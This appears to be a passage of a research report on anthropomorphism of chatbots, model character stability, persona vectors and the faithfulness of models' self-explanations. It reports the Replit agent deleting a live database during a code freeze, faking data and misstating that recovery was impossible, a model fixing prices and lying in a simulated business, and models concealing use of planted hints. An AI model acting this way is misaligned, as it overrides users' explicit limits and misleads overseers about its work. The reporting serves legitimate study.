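People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave an average human-likeness rating of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Japan was in the lower group, although writers often expect Japanese traditions that attribute spirit to objects to make people more open to humanising machines. Ratings tended to be higher in countries culturally further from the United States, but with only ten countries this could easily be chance.

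It is also unclear whether using chatbots makes people see more of a mind in them. According to the University of Waterloo's account of the 2024 survey, people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. Imprint's *Tool or conscious entity?* reports that the researchers had expected the opposite. But Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant difference in human-likeness ratings between light and heavy users of AI. Even where the link exists, it may be because people who see something like a mind in ChatGPT enjoy it more and so use it more.

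### What people hear beforehand

A description can change how people see a chatbot before it has written anything. In 2023 Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT told each of 310 people that a mental-health chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. The descriptions had nothing to do with how the chatbot worked. Of the people told it was caring, 88% believed it, compared with 44% of those told it was manipulative. People who believed the chatbot had caring motives rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

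The descriptions had more effect when the chatbot used GPT-3, an early large language model, than when it was a simple rule-based program like ELIZA. A language model's replies depend on what the user writes, so someone who expects kindness may write warmly and get a warm reply, which then supports their belief.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* tested descriptions of language models in general. In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. The videos shared an introduction and a conclusion but presented language models as machines, tools or companions. These three presentations followed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physical mechanism, by what a thing is designed to do, and by what it believes and wants.

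Participants then rated 40 mental capacities on the seven-point scale. Those who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The video raised ratings of emotional capacities from 1.62 to 2.15 and cognitive ones from 4.47 to 5.00, but did not affect ratings of bodily capacities such as getting tired. The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities mentioned in the video, so people were not merely repeating what they had heard.

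People who watched the machine or tool video gave ratings no lower than those of people who watched nothing, perhaps because most people already thought of language models roughly as machines or tools. Even after the companion video, the average rating for emotional capacities stayed near the bottom of the scale, so the video mostly made people less sure that language models lack these capacities, rather than persuading them that the models have them.

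The effect appeared again in August 2025, when 604 new participants rated ten of the capacities. By then ratings of cognitive abilities had fallen somewhat, from 5.58 to 5.22, while the emotional ones had hardly changed. Some of the companion group first answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious system that was often wrong or contradicted itself, and they gave lower cognitive ratings than those who had only watched the video (5.41 against 5.83). Both studies measured beliefs within minutes of the video, so they do not show whether the effect of a single viewing would last.

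Americans have come to describe AI in more human terms. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) collected about 11,800 metaphors from US adults between May 2023 and August 2024 by asking them for the best metaphor for how AI works. The most common were a tool, a brain and a search engine. Over the period, comparisons to a friend, a teacher or an assistant became more frequent, while comparisons to a computer or search engine became less frequent.

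To measure how human-like each metaphor was, the researchers replaced "AI" with a blank and had a language model compute how probable different pronouns were:

A = log [P("he" or "she") / P("it")]

"He is a teacher" is a more probable sentence than "It is a teacher", so the metaphor "AI is a teacher" has a positive A score and counts as human-like. The share of metaphors that were human-like rose by 34%. Separate measures of warmth and competence rose by 41% and fell by 8%, respectively.

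People who use a metaphor don't necessarily mean it literally, though. One participant compared AI to a professor "because it always has the answer", a comment on its knowledge that could also describe an encyclopedia. In surveys by Colombatto's team over almost the same period, the share of people who attributed no consciousness at all to ChatGPT rose from 33% to 43%. The comparison is rough because the samples differed and the later survey included an additional task. But it suggests that people can become more willing to call AI a friend while becoming less willing to say that it feels anything.

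### Varying answers and the idea of a will

If people humanise things partly to predict them, a chatbot that gives different answers to the same question should seem more like a person than one that always repeats itself. In *Making sense by making sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) found more generally that unpredictability increases anthropomorphism. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes brain-imaging work in which thinking about objects activated the same regions as thinking about other people's mental states. Epley took this as a sign that seeing a mind in an object "may not be mere metaphor". The overlap is not strong evidence that people believe objects have minds, since people also work out the thoughts of characters in novels.

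Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, studied a case closer to that of repeated questions. They asked people to imagine a machine that behaves almost exactly like a human being. Given exactly the same inputs, it would either behave the same way every time or be able to behave differently each time. People rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the machine probably had a conscious mental life. The average was 2.54 for the deterministic machine and 4.17 for the one that could vary. In a second experiment, which dropped conscious decision-making from the question, the averages were 2.71 and 3.98. A third experiment, with more participants, also found a difference.

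To its user, a chatbot that samples its answers seems to fit the second description. But 4 was the neutral point on the scale, so variation only moved people from disagreement to indecision. They were also reading about an imaginary humanoid, and may react differently to a chatbot that recommends two different restaurants.

Björnsson and Shepherd also described machines whose makers either could or could not predict and control them. This did not significantly affect ratings of consciousness, which seems to conflict with the work on unpredictability. In the third experiment, however, it did affect ratings of free will and of making choices. Perhaps an unpredictable machine seems to have a will of its own, but people need a further reason to think it feels anything.

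Unpredictable behavior is weak evidence of intention, since dice are unpredictable too. Suppose a chatbot refuses a certain harmless request in 30% of new chats. Someone who gets a refusal, opens a new chat, adds "please, it's for my daughter" and gets what they wanted would naturally conclude that the chatbot had taken pity on them. Yet if the plea has no effect, 70% of the people who try it after a refusal will still succeed, and to each of them it will look as if the plea worked.

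People's knowledge affects which explanation they choose. In the work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro mentioned in the previous section, novices thought the model was acting on its own when experienced users saw an error. According to *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, this led to a more general fear of AI among the novices. Epley and colleagues would predict the novices' explanation, because people who have no technical explanation will use a human one.

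The finding is hard to reconcile with the 2024 survey, in which heavier users attributed more consciousness to chatbots. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Frequent users may learn that odd answers happen and mean little, while the many fluent answers strengthen their impression that the chatbot has a mind. Technical knowledge does not always prevent that impression. In 2022 a Google engineer publicly claimed that LaMDA, the company's conversational system, was sentient after it produced text about its emotions and self-awareness.

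### Holding both pictures at once

Many people see a chatbot as both machine-like and human-like. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Participants kept a diary of these conversations for two weeks, many shared the transcripts, and all gave interviews. The researchers concluded that 22 of the participants had an "artificial human" mental model, which combined human-like and machine-like qualities.

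A participant whom the researchers call Syrl described a chatbot as having no face, body or real emotions, while also calling it "my friend, maybe like, you know, best friend". Syrl found it "a bit difficult to face" that the chatbot did not understand what Syrl was trying to say. Other participants compared the experience to role play or to suspending disbelief. These users seem to have been in a similar position to someone who cries at a film while knowing that the actor is fine.

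People also benefited from seeing a chatbot both as a machine and as something like a person. Several felt free to confide in it because they thought a machine could not judge them, and kept returning because its replies made them feel heard. Seeing it as a machine could also mislead them. Some participants thought a chatbot was objective because it wasn't human, although it learns from text that people wrote and from people's preferences between answers. All the participants were committed users, so their views may be more elaborate than those of casual users.

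Because the two pictures coexist, ordinary language is hard to interpret. Another participant, April, said that a chatbot "can't have thoughts or feelings or opinions of its own", but also complained that "it wants to tell you" what you want to hear. April probably used "wants" as shorthand for a tendency to agree with the user, since the two statements conflict if taken literally. A participant called Owen attributed the same tendency to the company's motives rather than the software's, because the company would lose customers if its chatbot kept opposing them.

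Describing a chatbot in terms of beliefs and goals is a useful shorthand. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that one can predict what ChatGPT will produce by treating it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant with matching beliefs and goals. In Dennett's terms, the user is explaining behaviour by beliefs and wants, as a chess player does when saying that the computer wants to trade queens. Some philosophers go further and argue that such predictions succeed because the model really has something like beliefs. People can use these words successfully without settling whether they correspond to anything stable in a chatbot, which is the subject of the next section.

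People's actions are better evidence of what they believe about a chatbot than the words they use to describe it. Someone who says that a chatbot "hates" long documents, and so splits the document in two, is using shorthand. If they instead apologise to it for the length and expect better work because it is no longer annoyed, they probably mean the word more literally. This test is imperfect, because Reeves and Nass would expect some people to apologise out of habit. A participant called Xiam was close to the boundary between shorthand and literal belief, saying that certain versions of Claude "subjectively" felt as though they actually cared about people.

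The shorthand is least helpful when an answer changes for no reason that concerns the user. "It wants to help me" is a fair guide to how a chatbot will handle an ordinary request, but it doesn't explain a reply that changed because the software randomly picked a different token. Someone who uses "wants" as shorthand can drop the word and attribute the change to chance, but someone who means it literally has to find a motive, and may decide that the chatbot has changed its mind, lost patience or been hiding something.

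## Is there a stable character behind the answers?

People who explain a chatbot's replies by what it wants or believes assume that something about it stays the same between replies. Sceptics say that a chatbot has no intentions and is not even consistent. Both sides have good evidence, partly because a chatbot can have a steady manner and still be unable to keep a single number in mind.

### Twenty questions

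*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) makes the sceptical case with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Suppose a person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it. After a dozen questions the person gives up, and the chatbot names a violin, which fits all its answers. The person then regenerates that last reply, and this time the chatbot names a guitar, which also fits. A player who had thought of a violin at the start would have named it both times.

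The model had not settled on an object before it generated the name. Its context held only the questions and answers, and each answer ruled out some objects. Shanahan and colleagues describe the remaining objects as "in superposition", a term from physics.

This test is informative only when the object changes. If the chatbot names a violin every time, it may still have had no object in mind, because greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would produce the same answer each time.

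Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of a chatbot's character. In their view, the model keeps many possible roles open and narrows them down as the conversation goes on, like an actor in improvised theatre, without ever committing to one. But they were mainly describing models fresh from pretraining. Companies then train chatbots further, which makes some roles far more probable than others, so the argument about objects does not settle the question about character.

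### Thinking of a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They told a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After a reply confirming that it had done so, they asked whether the number was, say, 4. They asked about each of the ten numbers in 200 new conversations, with one such question per conversation.

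Suppose a person playing this game picks 7 in 60% of games and 3 in the other 40%, and always answers truthfully. The chance of a "yes" is then 60% when the question is about 7, 40% when it is about 3, and zero for the other eight numbers. These chances add up to 1, and they would do so however the person liked to choose, because exactly one number is right in each game:

Σᵢ P("yes" to i) = Σᵢ P(the number is i) = 1

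The sum was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models. These models answered "no" to almost every number, as if they had thought of none. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were estimating whether a guess would be right, and a single guess out of ten is usually wrong.

Two models came close to 1, but this does not mean that they had picked a number. When the researchers changed the range for one of them, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, the sum changed too:

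| Range of numbers | Sum of the chances of "yes" |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2.18 |
| 1 to 5 | 1.60 |
| 1 to 7 | 0.92 |
| 1 to 10 | 1.09 |
| 1 to 20 | 0.08 |
| 1 to 40 | 0.005 |

When the model had three numbers to choose from, it answered "yes" to each candidate about 73% of the time on average. A truthful player with one number in mind could say "yes" to only one of the three, an average of about 33%. With ten numbers, the model mostly answered "yes" to 7, which people also tend to favour.

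A second game in the same paper is weaker evidence. GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things, such as "Is it heavier than an elephant?" Its answers contradicted one another in 173 of 200 games. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a hidden object, but contradictions still occurred in 158 of 200 games when they told the model before each question which object it was supposed to have in mind. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from mistakes in comparing the objects.

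### Writing the choice down

A chatbot can keep a secret if it can write it somewhere the user can't see, such as the hidden monologue that Shanahan and colleagues mention in a footnote. Reasoning models write text before they answer, but standard chat interfaces usually discard that text after each reply, so a secret word chosen there is lost by the next turn. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models from late 2025.

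They then measured it on four open models. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the other player guesses its letters. After four turns, the researchers made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. All five candidates fitted the letters so far, and one was the word the model had revealed. A run passed only if the model confirmed the revealed word, rejected the other four, and had not given the word away earlier.

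| Model | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning kept | Short private notes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from 50 runs. The private notes in the last column usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the full reasoning. Four existing memory systems did not help, because they save and search the visible conversation and the word had never appeared there. Runs with these systems passed between 0% and 14% of the time.

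Keeping the reasoning worked less reliably in a second task, in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose. Pass rates ranged from 16% to 82% with the reasoning kept, and from 2% to 26% without it. Qwen3 32B, which often gave the illness away, had the lowest pass rate with the reasoning kept. When a student practises on an ordinary chatbot, the simulated patient may have no particular disease.

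Baldelli and colleagues also prove that no model can play the game properly from the visible conversation alone. Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e", so the word could be "cake" or "name", and the player guesses K. The host must fill in a K if the word is "cake" but not if it is "name". But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the model computes the same probabilities for its reply, and these cannot be right for both words.

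The proof works only if the secret can differ between games. A program that used "cake" as its secret in every game would answer consistently without remembering anything, because the word would be part of the program. A chatbot's character could be stable in the same way. The weights are the same in every conversation, so a manner that training has built into them will appear each time without a saved note.

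### A steady tendency in varying answers

A loaded die that lands on six half the time has a stable bias, even though nobody can predict the next throw. A trained character can be stable in the same way, because training shapes the probabilities from which the chatbot samples every answer.

Unlike a die's, a chatbot's probabilities depend on the context. Suppose two chatbots each advise caution in 70% of their answers about an investment. The first does so 70% of the time however people phrase the question. The second always does so if the question includes "risk", but only 40% of the time if it includes "opportunity", and people use the two wordings equally often. Only the first has a tendency that holds across wordings, but someone who asked about the "risk" ten times would get ten warnings from the second and about seven from the first, and would probably think the second had the firmer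 views.

A search for stable character therefore has to vary the wording and the situation as well as repeat the question.

### Do expressed values hold steady?

When researchers do vary the wording, the values that models express often change. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' stated value preferences can be highly sensitive to phrasing. It also describes a concern that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. The mixed results on moral dilemmas described earlier fit this concern.

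Questionnaires about values or personality can also mislead because a model may tend to give the same answer whatever the question is. In the test of published hypotheses described earlier, GPT-5 mini leaned heavily towards "true". A model with that tendency might agree both that it enjoys parties and that it avoids them, so it would look sociable or shy depending on which statement was scored. Researchers can detect this by including opposite statements and changing the order of the options. If a trait disappears under these checks, the model probably never had it.

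Some tendencies do persist in unfamiliar settings. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's unfinished message instead of replying to it. In the message, the user says a coin toss will decide which of two tasks to assign. If the coin lands heads, the task is to calculate the odds of rolling a seven with two dice; if it lands tails, the task is to write a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message stops just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

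The researchers repeated this with 50 combinations of tasks that earlier testing had ranked among the model's most and least preferred, including versions with heads and tails swapped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the preferred outcome a much higher probability, while the same model before its further training typically gave each outcome about 50%. The tendency therefore came from the further training, and it affected text the chatbot was not supposed to be writing in its own voice. However, the poisoned water example is an extreme contrast. A model may avoid such tasks very reliably and still have no settled view on a close moral question.

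The chatbot's usual character also depends on the chat format. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats but left out the usual markers of a conversation, it treated the request as a line in a computer file and generated the rest of the file instead of writing a poem.

### Personas inside the model

Anthropic's interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has looked for a physical basis for these tendencies. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers known as activations. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in these lists that correspond to a character trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the calculation as a difference between two averages:

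v = (average activation when the trait is present) − (average activation when it is absent)

Adding a multiple of v to the activations strengthens the trait in the model's answers, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Marks and colleagues report that this worked for traits such as "evil", flattery and a tendency to make things up. Prompts and training also shifted the model along the same directions. A trait can therefore correspond to something measurable in the model, but it is not fixed, because a prompt can shift it.

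Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the idea to the whole character of a chatbot. They had three open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta answer the same questions in 275 roles, and recorded the average activations for each role. The roles differed most along a line from characters such as ghosts and bards to ones such as reviewers and consultants, and this line was very similar in all three models. Each model's default character was close to the reviewer and consultant end. They then defined the assistant axis as the average activations for the default character minus the average for the other roles.

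The researchers tested whether the axis affects behaviour by changing the activations directly. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

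Ordinary conversation can also move a model along the axis. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three models stayed close to their default character in conversations about coding or writing. They moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions of whether AI is aware of itself. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B drifted until its replies encouraged suicidal thoughts.

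The content of the user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message, and that training ties a model to its default character only "loosely". They tested mid-sized models with simulated users, so today's leading chatbots may drift more or less.

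The researchers also found a way to limit the drift, which they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the assistant axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, and subtracting −2v raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. In tests with prompts that used a role to elicit harmful answers, capping cut the rate of such answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability.

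Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, propose a "persona selection model" to explain where the default character comes from. They suggest that pretraining teaches a language model to imitate many characters, because predicting a novel or a forum argument requires some model of the people in it. Further training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Lu and colleagues found some support for this in models that had only been through pretraining. When pushed towards the assistant end, these models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants or friendly people.

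The theory also explains why training a model to write insecure code led it to express a wish to harm people. A person who secretly plants flaws in code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training favoured a malicious character. When researchers changed the training prompts to ask for insecure code openly, training on the same code no longer had this effect.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and some behaviour fits it poorly. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model confirmed the sum in its reasoning, denied it at the start of its reply, and reversed the denial in the next lines. They suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failed. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for a character while behaviour unlike a human's can be explained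 as a poor portrayal of one.

### Does successful prediction justify talk of beliefs?

A stable character would make a chatbot more predictable, and some philosophers think that having beliefs and goals mostly consists of being predictable in this way. To predict a system's behavior using Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, we assume the system is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The chess player in the previous section uses this method when saying that the computer wants to trade queens.

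Philosophers disagree about what such success proves. Freire and colleagues regard the stance as a practical strategy that makes no claim about what a system really is. *The relevance of ontological commitments* (2014) concludes from Dennett's work that predictive success justifies accepting beliefs and desires as real, just as it does for electrons.

Dennett also had a reply to the objection that a chatbot is "only" computing probabilities. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) recounts his story of Martians who can predict everything humans do from physics alone. Dennett argued that the Martians would still miss real patterns in human behaviour if they never thought of humans as having beliefs and wants. By the same reasoning, a complete account of how a chatbot picks tokens would not rule out that it has beliefs.

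*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies a similar view, interpretationism, to language models. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. The paper argues that models' use of new names to refer to things is easier to explain this way than by the details of how they are built. It concludes only that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true, and accepts the argument about names, should become somewhat more confident that language models have beliefs.

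The stance wrongly predicts that a player in the twenty-questions game who has announced a choice will stick to it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a more general difficulty. Talk of beliefs is often useful for language models, but attributing a belief to a model can be much harder than attributing one to a person or an animal. A change of context can easily change what a model seems to believe, and a model readily treats a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The stance works best when a model behaves consistently across contexts, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 does in avoiding harmful tasks, and worst when rewording a question reverses the answer.

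Even when the predictions succeed, the beliefs may belong to a character and not to the model. Readers can predict what Hamlet will do from what he wants without thinking that the book wants anything. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a model can play a character with beliefs and intentions but has none of its own. Marks and colleagues likewise think it reasonable to attribute goals to the Assistant, even if attributing them to the underlying model would be a mistake. In *Large Language Models*, Shanahan accepts that future changes to these systems could gradually make it more legitimate to say that they literally have beliefs.

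Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kind. This conclusion depends on a contested theory of meaning. Freire and colleagues describe other theories in which a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, which a language model could capture.

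Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" to describe a chatbot's behaviour without deciding whether its beliefs are genuine. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether they are. The terms still seem useful for someone who only wants to predict the next answer.

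Chalmers also argues that the quasi-beliefs belong to a virtual entity tied to one thread of conversation, rather than to the model or the computer that runs it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which remains the same cart even if several computers around the world store and update it. If Chalmers is right, a person who gets "yes" in one chat and "no" in another has consulted two different entities, and neither has changed its answer.

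### Goals and consciousness

A chatbot can behave consistently without pursuing a goal. One may nearly always compare time to a river, but nothing suggests that it does so to achieve anything. Goal-directed behaviour can also vary a great deal. A chess program may open differently in every game and still play to win.

Marks and colleagues roughly define agency as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. Researchers can test for it by placing obstacles in a system's way and checking whether it finds another route to the same result. Some current systems show behaviour of this kind. When researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated business and told it to maximise profits, it agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. This is good evidence of goal-directed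 behaviour within the task, but the instructions supplied the goal. To show that the model has lasting aims of its own, researchers would need to find the same aim across many tasks that did not mention it.

Whether chatbots are conscious, meaning that they have experiences, is a separate question. Their reports of feelings are poor evidence, because language models learn from text in which people describe their own feelings. Lu and colleagues' altered version of Qwen, playing an economist, even claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Researchers instead look for features that theories of consciousness treat as important, such as feedback loops in processing or a central workspace that shares information across the system. One such assessment, reported by Freire and colleagues, found that current systems did not appear to be conscious but that future ones might have some of these features.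 Other theories require a living body, which would rule out any computer program.

Freire and colleagues cite two surveys of experts. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 82% rejected it or leaned against it. The survey came two years before ChatGPT, so the philosophers were judging much simpler systems. In a more recent survey, the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024, a 25% chance that one would exist by 2034, and a 70% chance by 2100.

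Repeating a question cannot help settle whether a chatbot is conscious. Björnsson and Shepherd found that varying answers may make a machine seem more conscious, but random sampling can produce them without any conscious experience, and a conscious being could give the same answer every time.

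## Can a chatbot explain why it did something?

Asking a colleague why they made a mistake is often useful because they may remember the cause, such as misreading an email. Many people ask chatbots the same question. *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on AI Weirdness, a blog about the odd behaviour of AI systems, notes that even journalists do this and then treat the explanation "as if it means anything". As a demonstration, the blogger falsely told ChatGPT that it had urged a startup to hire a giraffe as its chief executive, and ChatGPT apologized.

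### The Replit incident

Replit is a platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent more than 100 hours building an app on it and posted about his progress. According to The Stack, the agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the first serious trouble to July 17, when Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up bugs all day with fake data and reports. The next day he reported that it had deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. The app was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, so the agent was supposed to change nothing. By SaaStr's count, Lemkin had given it eleven warnings in capital letters.

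Lemkin then asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission, and it replied that it had, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. It called this "a catastrophic failure on my part" and, when asked for a rating, scored the catastrophe at 95 out of 100. To explain the deletion, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

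The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY reproduces a post in which Lemkin reports that the rollback, which returns a Replit project to an earlier state, had worked. Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data, but describes the recovery as manual.

The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback also reverses database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Lemkin called the false statement a lie, but the agent's lack of access to those documents could explain it without any intention to deceive.

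Masad confirmed the deletion, but no one has confirmed the agent's claim that it panicked. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't work out what led to the deletion. Even so, SaaStr repeated in its review of the incident that the agent ran destructive commands after it "panicked" on seeing empty query results. Investigators could use a log to check whether the queries came back empty just before the deletion, but not whether the agent panicked. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such an agent's claims instead of relying on them.

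### Where the explanation comes from

A model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other reply, one token at a time from its context. The context for Lemkin's agent probably included his complaints, a question that assumed it had done something wrong, and some record of its commands. People often mention panic when they describe their own accidents, so "panicked" was a likely next word, whatever had caused the deletion.

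The context also leaves out part of what determined the original answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to recommend one restaurant, and the model gives a Thai place a probability of 45% and an Italian place 55%. The software then randomly draws the Thai place. When the user asks why, the context contains that recommendation, so the model will probably mention the Thai place's good reviews and location. If the software had drawn the Italian place, the model would have praised that instead. Both explanations might be accurate about the restaurants, but neither would mention the random draw, which happened outside the model.

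Training does little to correct this. Companies train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer, and a person comparing two explanations can judge which is more plausible but can't see which one matches the model's computation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' explanations of their own answers are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, and that a tendency to agree with the user can distort them further. In the Weber case, Copilot's reply to Judge Schopf about its own reliability has the same weakness.

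One Useful Thing's *How to Get an AI to Lie to You* goes too far when it tells readers that asking an AI how it reached a decision will "guarantee a lie". A model has access to both its earlier words and the activations it computed for them, which may contain some information about what made those words probable. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much of an explanation is accurate.

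### Adding 36 and 59

In one case, researchers could compare a model's explanation with its actual computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One part of the model estimates the sum at around 92. Another works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together these give 95.

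When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. That method is correct, but the model had not used it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums.

The same research found that a model's account of its steps can be accurate or invented. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it had computed the square root of 64, and the researchers found this step inside the model. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that they found no trace of. Their method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, so finding no trace of a calculation is weaker evidence of a false explanation than finding a different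 method, as they did in the addition example.

### Testing explanations from outside

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the question, without looking inside the model. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that mentions a detail if and only if adding that detail changed the decision. For example, if adding an applicant's age makes a model reject a loan application it would otherwise have approved, a faithful explanation would mention age.

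Models have often failed tests like this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which the correct option always came first in a prompt's worked examples. The models came to favour the first option, but generally gave other reasons for their choices. When researchers planted hints about the answer, models used them but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

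These tests have weaknesses too. Since a chatbot's answers vary by chance, a single changed answer does not prove that the added detail caused the change. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that asking for an explanation can also affect the answer. Newer models are less easily misled by planted hints, so researchers learn less than they used to from tests that rely on such hints.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question, first without seeing its explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

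gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with gains of 11% to 36.5%.

Part of the shortfall from 100% comes from random variation, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. For one Qwen model, a predictor that always picked the most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the explanations. Randomness accounts for about a third of the shortfall for that model.

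Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

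### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

A person knows when they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, but others have to infer it from what that person says or how they look. Philosophers call this privileged access, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the hunger example to explain why it matters for language models. A model that could explain its answers only by reading them, as anyone else can, would lack this access, though its explanations could still be useful.

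Mayne and colleagues tested for privileged access by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced larger gains, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. The substitutes therefore provided about nine-tenths of the predictive value, although the model that wrote them was given only the question and the answer.

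Binder and colleagues found a similar advantage in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from records of it. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second model predicted it. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song and colleagues object that one model may simply have been better at the task. For their own test, they asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

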